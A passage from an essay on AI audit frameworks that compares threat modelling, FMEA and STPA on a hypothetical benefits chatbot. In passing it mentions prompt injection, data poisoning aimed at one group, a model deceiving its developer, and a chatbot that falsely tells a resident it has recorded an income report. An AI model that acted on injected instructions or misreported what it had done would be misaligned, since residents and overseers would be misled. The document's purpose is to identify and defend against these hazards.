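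The example also shows how narrow the state laws are. Under California's definition, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer. Unless somebody was hurt, the break-in probably wouldn't qualify. The EU code is broader and calls for companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

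Outside auditors run similar tests, so more auditing could mean more accidents of this kind. It would help to add a criterion that someone other than the person who built the test environment must try to reach the internet from inside it before each test. This takes minutes and has a yes-or-no answer. The environment can change during a long test, so somebody should also watch for outgoing connections while the test runs.

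### The argument for a narrow scope

There are good practical reasons to keep frontier audits narrow. Few people can competently test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and they would have less time to do so if they also had to assess the model's effect on employment. An auditor can also give a company clear instructions for dealing with a stolen password or a missing filter, but not for dealing with long-term changes to a profession such as accountancy.

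Narrow rules are also easier to pass. California's governor vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047 in 2024, but SB 53, which an analysis for a California Assembly committee describes as much narrower and "very light-touch", became law. Starting with narrow rules did not prevent lawmakers from asking for more later, since New York has adopted nearly the same definitions and Illinois has added audits.

Critics can reply that readers won't notice what an audit left out. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades. Much of the public thinks a clean audit guarantees no fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest. A frontier company that passes an Illinois audit will be able to call itself independently audited, and few of its customers will know that the audit covered only catastrophic risk.

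A narrow scope also wastes access that is very hard to get. A frontier auditor may be the only outsider who can see a model's weights and training data, and could check for poisoned data or hidden bias on behalf of thousands of businesses that build on the model. If the audit leaves out these checks, nobody further down the supply chain can carry them out instead.

This reply is convincing for hazards that only someone with inside access can find, and frontier audits should include those hazards even when the likely harm falls well short of 50 deaths. It is less convincing for structural risks such as unemployment. An outside economist with good data on who uses AI and for what could learn nearly everything about unemployment that an auditor inside one company could. Requiring companies to publish that data would probably do more good than adding unemployment to the audit.

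## Ways to find hazards that the categories leave out

A framework's categories, narrow or broad, mainly lead auditors to hazards that its writers thought of. Engineers also have methods for starting from the system, mapping its parts and asking what could go wrong with each. Three methods of this kind suit AI audits: threat modelling, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

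The methods are easiest to compare on a single system, such as a hypothetical chatbot that a city benefits office uses to tell residents which benefits they may qualify for. The office rents the language model from a supplier. When a resident asks a question, the office's software searches a store of leaflets and rules and passes the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer. If the model can't answer, it writes HANDOVER, and the software sends the chat to a caseworker.

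### Threat modelling

A threat modeller draws how data flow through the system, asks who could interfere at each point, and records the answers. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) divides this work into four steps for generative AI. The analyst maps the flows and marks the boundaries where trust changes, lists the threats at each boundary, draws the steps an attacker could take, and chooses defences according to risk. For the chatbot, the record might begin like this:

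| Point in the system | Who could interfere | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's message | Anyone who opens the chat | A hidden instruction makes the model reveal other text it can see |
| Document store | Staff in any department with upload rights | The chatbot quotes a false or draft rule |
| Model | The supplier, or someone who breaks into its systems | The chatbot's behaviour changes |
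| Chat logs | Contractors who maintain the software | They read about residents' debts and illnesses |

Many analysts use STRIDE, a Microsoft method, as a prompt at each point. Its name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *STRIDE-AI* extends these to AI, so that tampering includes contaminating the training data. An analyst who follows it would consider data poisoning at the row for the model.

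That row also reveals a hazard with no attacker, which an analyst who thinks only about people with bad intentions could easily overlook. The supplier could replace the model with a newer version without telling its customers. If the new model writes "I'll pass you to a colleague" instead of HANDOVER, the office's software won't recognise the phrase, and residents will wait for a caseworker who never comes.

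### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA goes through a system part by part and asks how each could fail and what would follow. It dates from a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

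risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

With invented scores, part of the chatbot's analysis might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Scores | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | An old income limit stays in the store after the rules change | The chatbot tells eligible people that they don't qualify | 8 × 5 × 8 | 320 |
| Handover | Chats go to a mailbox that nobody reads | Urgent requests wait for days | 8 × 3 × 6 | 144 |
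| Model | The supplier's service goes down | Residents phone the office | 3 × 4 × 1 | 12 |

The old income limit ranks highest largely because it is hard to detect. The chatbot's answer is fluent and based on a genuine leaflet, and residents who trust it never apply. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of failure in its own version of FMEA, noting that changes in the documents a system searches can pass directly into its answers. It also lists changes to a supplier's interface, weak control over changes and unclear routes for escalating a problem.

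Multiplying the ratings can give very different failures the same score. A rare disaster (10 × 2 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5) both get 100, so some teams also review every failure above a certain severity, whatever its score.

### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA examines parts, so it can miss harm that arises when every part works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for these cases by starting from the outcomes people want to avoid. It has four steps:

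1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, the actions they take and the feedback they get.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

A loss can involve anything that the people affected value. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI ethics, includes loss of fairness among its losses. For the benefits office, the losses might include a family going without money it is entitled to.

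Handing a chat to a caseworker is one of the chatbot's control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The chatbot answers a question about an eviction itself |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The chatbot hands over routine questions, and urgent ones wait behind them |
| It comes too early or too late | The caseworker gets the chat after the deadline for an appeal |
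| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The caseworker's session closes before the resident has sent the form |

Residents take control actions too, such as telling the office when their income rises. Suppose a resident reports a raise to the chatbot, which replies, "Thanks, I've noted that." The chatbot has no connection to the benefits records, so the office keeps paying the old amount and months later demands the money back. The resident wrongly believed that the chatbot could pass on the report, and its reply confirmed that belief, even though the reply was polite and the records system processed everything it received.

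### Why a five-category checklist would probably miss these

An audit organised by ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity could miss the silent update, the old income limit and the unreported change of income. An ethics committee could have approved the chatbot after careful discussion, and the errors might affect every group equally, expose no personal data and involve no attack.

Of ForHumanity's categories, Trust comes closest to covering this hazard because it includes validity and reliability. But the chatbot could have passed an accuracy test before launch, because the supplier hadn't yet changed the model and the leaflet was still correct. A performance indicator might catch the update later if someone had chosen the right one, such as the share of chats that reach a caseworker. The analysis gives the office a reason to choose that indicator.

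The remedies take fairly little work. The office could rerun fifty saved questions every morning, give each leaflet an expiry date, and have the chatbot tell residents that it can't update their records. An auditor can check whether the office has done each of these.

### Trials on AI systems

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI threat modelling methods on one company's system, which uses a rented language model to read customers' emails and write market reports. Nine of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language model applications applied to the system. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered four each. All three methods identified data poisoning, but none identified supply-chain weaknesses, even though the system depended on an outside supplier's model. An analyst using these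 methods on the benefits chatbot could therefore have missed the silent update.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. One said, about data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". This is encouraging, but the developers hadn't used the methods themselves, and results from one system can't show how well the methods work on others.

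In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness even if a doctor misdiagnosed a baby after misreading or overtrusting its alerts. They also found hazards where model updates outpace safeguards, and where the people who build a model have no way to give feedback to those who collected its data.

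They turned this experience into a guideline, PHASE, which suggests four to six losses and two to six hazards as a manageable start. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. It is plausible that ordinary audits would miss these hazards, but the study didn't include a conventional audit of the same systems, so it doesn't measure how often they do.

The best evidence that even careful analyses leave gaps comes from radiotherapy. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied an AI system that plans cancer treatment. Two earlier expert analyses had listed 68 and 290 possible failures. Team members asked four language models for more, got 190 suggestions, and kept 79 after removing duplicates, irrelevant ideas and failures already listed.

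The three new failures that the experts scored as most serious all concerned responsibility. Staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software had done it, staff members might each leave the checking to someone else, or the clinic might never assign anyone to check the outlines that guide the radiation. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own safeguards made the failures less likely.

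The language models were much worse at ranking failures than at suggesting them. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, and the two rankings agreed little better than chance (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). An audit team could sensibly use a model to extend its list of failures, but people should decide what to fix first.

None of these three studies measured whether the system caused less harm after the analysis.

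### Cards and grids

A team without a trained analyst can start with a set of cards such as PLOT4ai. Discussing its 86 cards for three minutes each would take a little over four hours. With one card, reproduced in *Auditing AI systems in practice*, the team considers whether it can receive and process new data on time when outside datasets change. With another, it considers whether it can confirm that its data sources are legitimate. That card includes advice for users of third-party systems to ask the vendor.

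The card on changing data could well lead somebody at the benefits office to think of the old income limit. But the cards are still a fixed list that doesn't mention HANDOVER or the office's leaflets, so someone who knows the system has to connect the cards to them.

Another simple method is to cross a list of causes with a list of harms and look for empty cells. In this invented example, each cell contains the check that an existing audit of the chatbot would apply:

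| Cause | A resident loses money | Personal data leak | Some groups get worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Security test | Security test | Empty |
| Change by the supplier | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Mistake by office staff | Empty | Staff training | Empty |
| Flaw in the training data | Accuracy test | Leak test | Bias test |

Half of the cells are empty, including the entire supplier row. The empty cell in the attacks row is also worth investigating, since somebody could poison the data to harm one group, as in the triage example.

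Some combinations are impossible or trivial, so an empty cell doesn't prove there is a gap. A filled cell may also contain a poor test. The grid grows quickly too. Crossing the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk with its eight main combinations of cause gives 192 cells, so a small grid for each system is probably more useful.

### Revising criteria from incident reports

Incident reports can reveal hazards that experts overlooked. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a 2012 hospital study, compared FMEA results for two antibiotics with the hospital trust's incident database. The expert groups had left out missed doses, the failures staff reported most often.

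Framework writers can do the same with AI incidents. For each one, they can ask which criterion would have caught the problem and draft a new criterion if none would have. ForHumanity's 2022 taxonomy already provides for such revisions.

Someone also has to collect the reports. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype that gathers failures from many studies in one database and lets staff submit new ones. A similar database for public-sector chatbots would let one office learn about a problem another had with an outdated leaflet before making the same mistake.

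Reports also miss some errors. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* that hospital staff may not report errors because they fear the consequences, feel guilty or lack time. An eligible resident whom the benefits office's chatbot turns away may never learn that it made an error. The office would have to read a sample of chats to find such cases.

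### Cost, skill and comparison

Färlin-Helin and colleagues introduced FMEA at a Finnish children's hospital, where staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time. Each completed analysis took two to four hours of meetings with three to six people, or 6 to 18 working hours in total. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a chatbot that advises thousands of people, but more complex systems take longer. For the insulin doser, Rismani's team met researchers every month for eight months.

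Acting on the results of a hazard analysis may be a greater burden than the analysis itself. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 studies and found that most of the recommended fixes added work, such as new procedures, extra checks and more training. No study discussed removing safeguards against low-ranking failures. If an AI audit adds a check for every hazard it finds, staff may eventually complete the checks without paying attention.

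Results also depend on who does the analysis and what they assume. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre scored 34 failures separately. For half of the failures, at least one of the three scores differed between staff by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The group then met to agree on scores, and removed two failures and added four. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators and found some apparently new hazards, such as the effect of English-word filters on how language changes. It acknowledges that different starting assumptions would have produced different results.

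Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists of hazards. This helps, but it multiplies the work.

These differences make it hard to compare audits. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing risk priority numbers between sites. Counting hazards doesn't help either. One radiosurgery study in their review found 132 failure modes with FMEA, but 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. If customers preferred vendors with short hazard lists, they would reward vendors for careless analysis.

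*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes fixed rules to make security assessments repeatable. An assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Software then calculates how feasible each attack is, using a fixed version of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The same scores always give the same result, and a reader can trace that result back to the evidence.

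The researchers tested this on five open-source projects. When they raised the scores for a selected set of controls, more attacks fell into the lowest feasibility band, but the worst remaining risk didn't change. The method could help a buyer compare two vendors' defences against known attacks. It would not find the old income limit, because an outdated leaflet isn't an attack.

### Using a fixed list and a system analysis together

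A fixed list lets readers compare audits and makes analysts less likely to overlook hazards such as bias or prompt injection. A system analysis finds problems that depend on how a particular organisation has built its system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines the two. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and areas of impact, work out how each could lead to harm, and consult a list of hazards for examples.

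An audit framework could keep its yes-or-no criteria and add one that requires a system analysis. But if the new criterion only requires a document, a company can meet it with a weak analysis. The auditor should choose a few hazards from the analysis and test the controls for them. At the benefits office, this could mean asking a question that requires a caseworker and checking whether one replies.

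The auditor should also look for hazards that the company's analysis left out, ideally by sketching the system before reading the analysis. A sketch of the chatbot, for example, would have to include the supplier. If the company's own diagram starts at the office's website, it omits the supplier, and the auditor has found a gap before running any tests.

Hazards that recur in these analyses should go into the fixed list. If auditors found silent model updates at ten organisations, the framework could require every company that rents a model to rerun a set of saved questions at regular intervals. The next auditor would then check for silent updates without having to rediscover the hazard.
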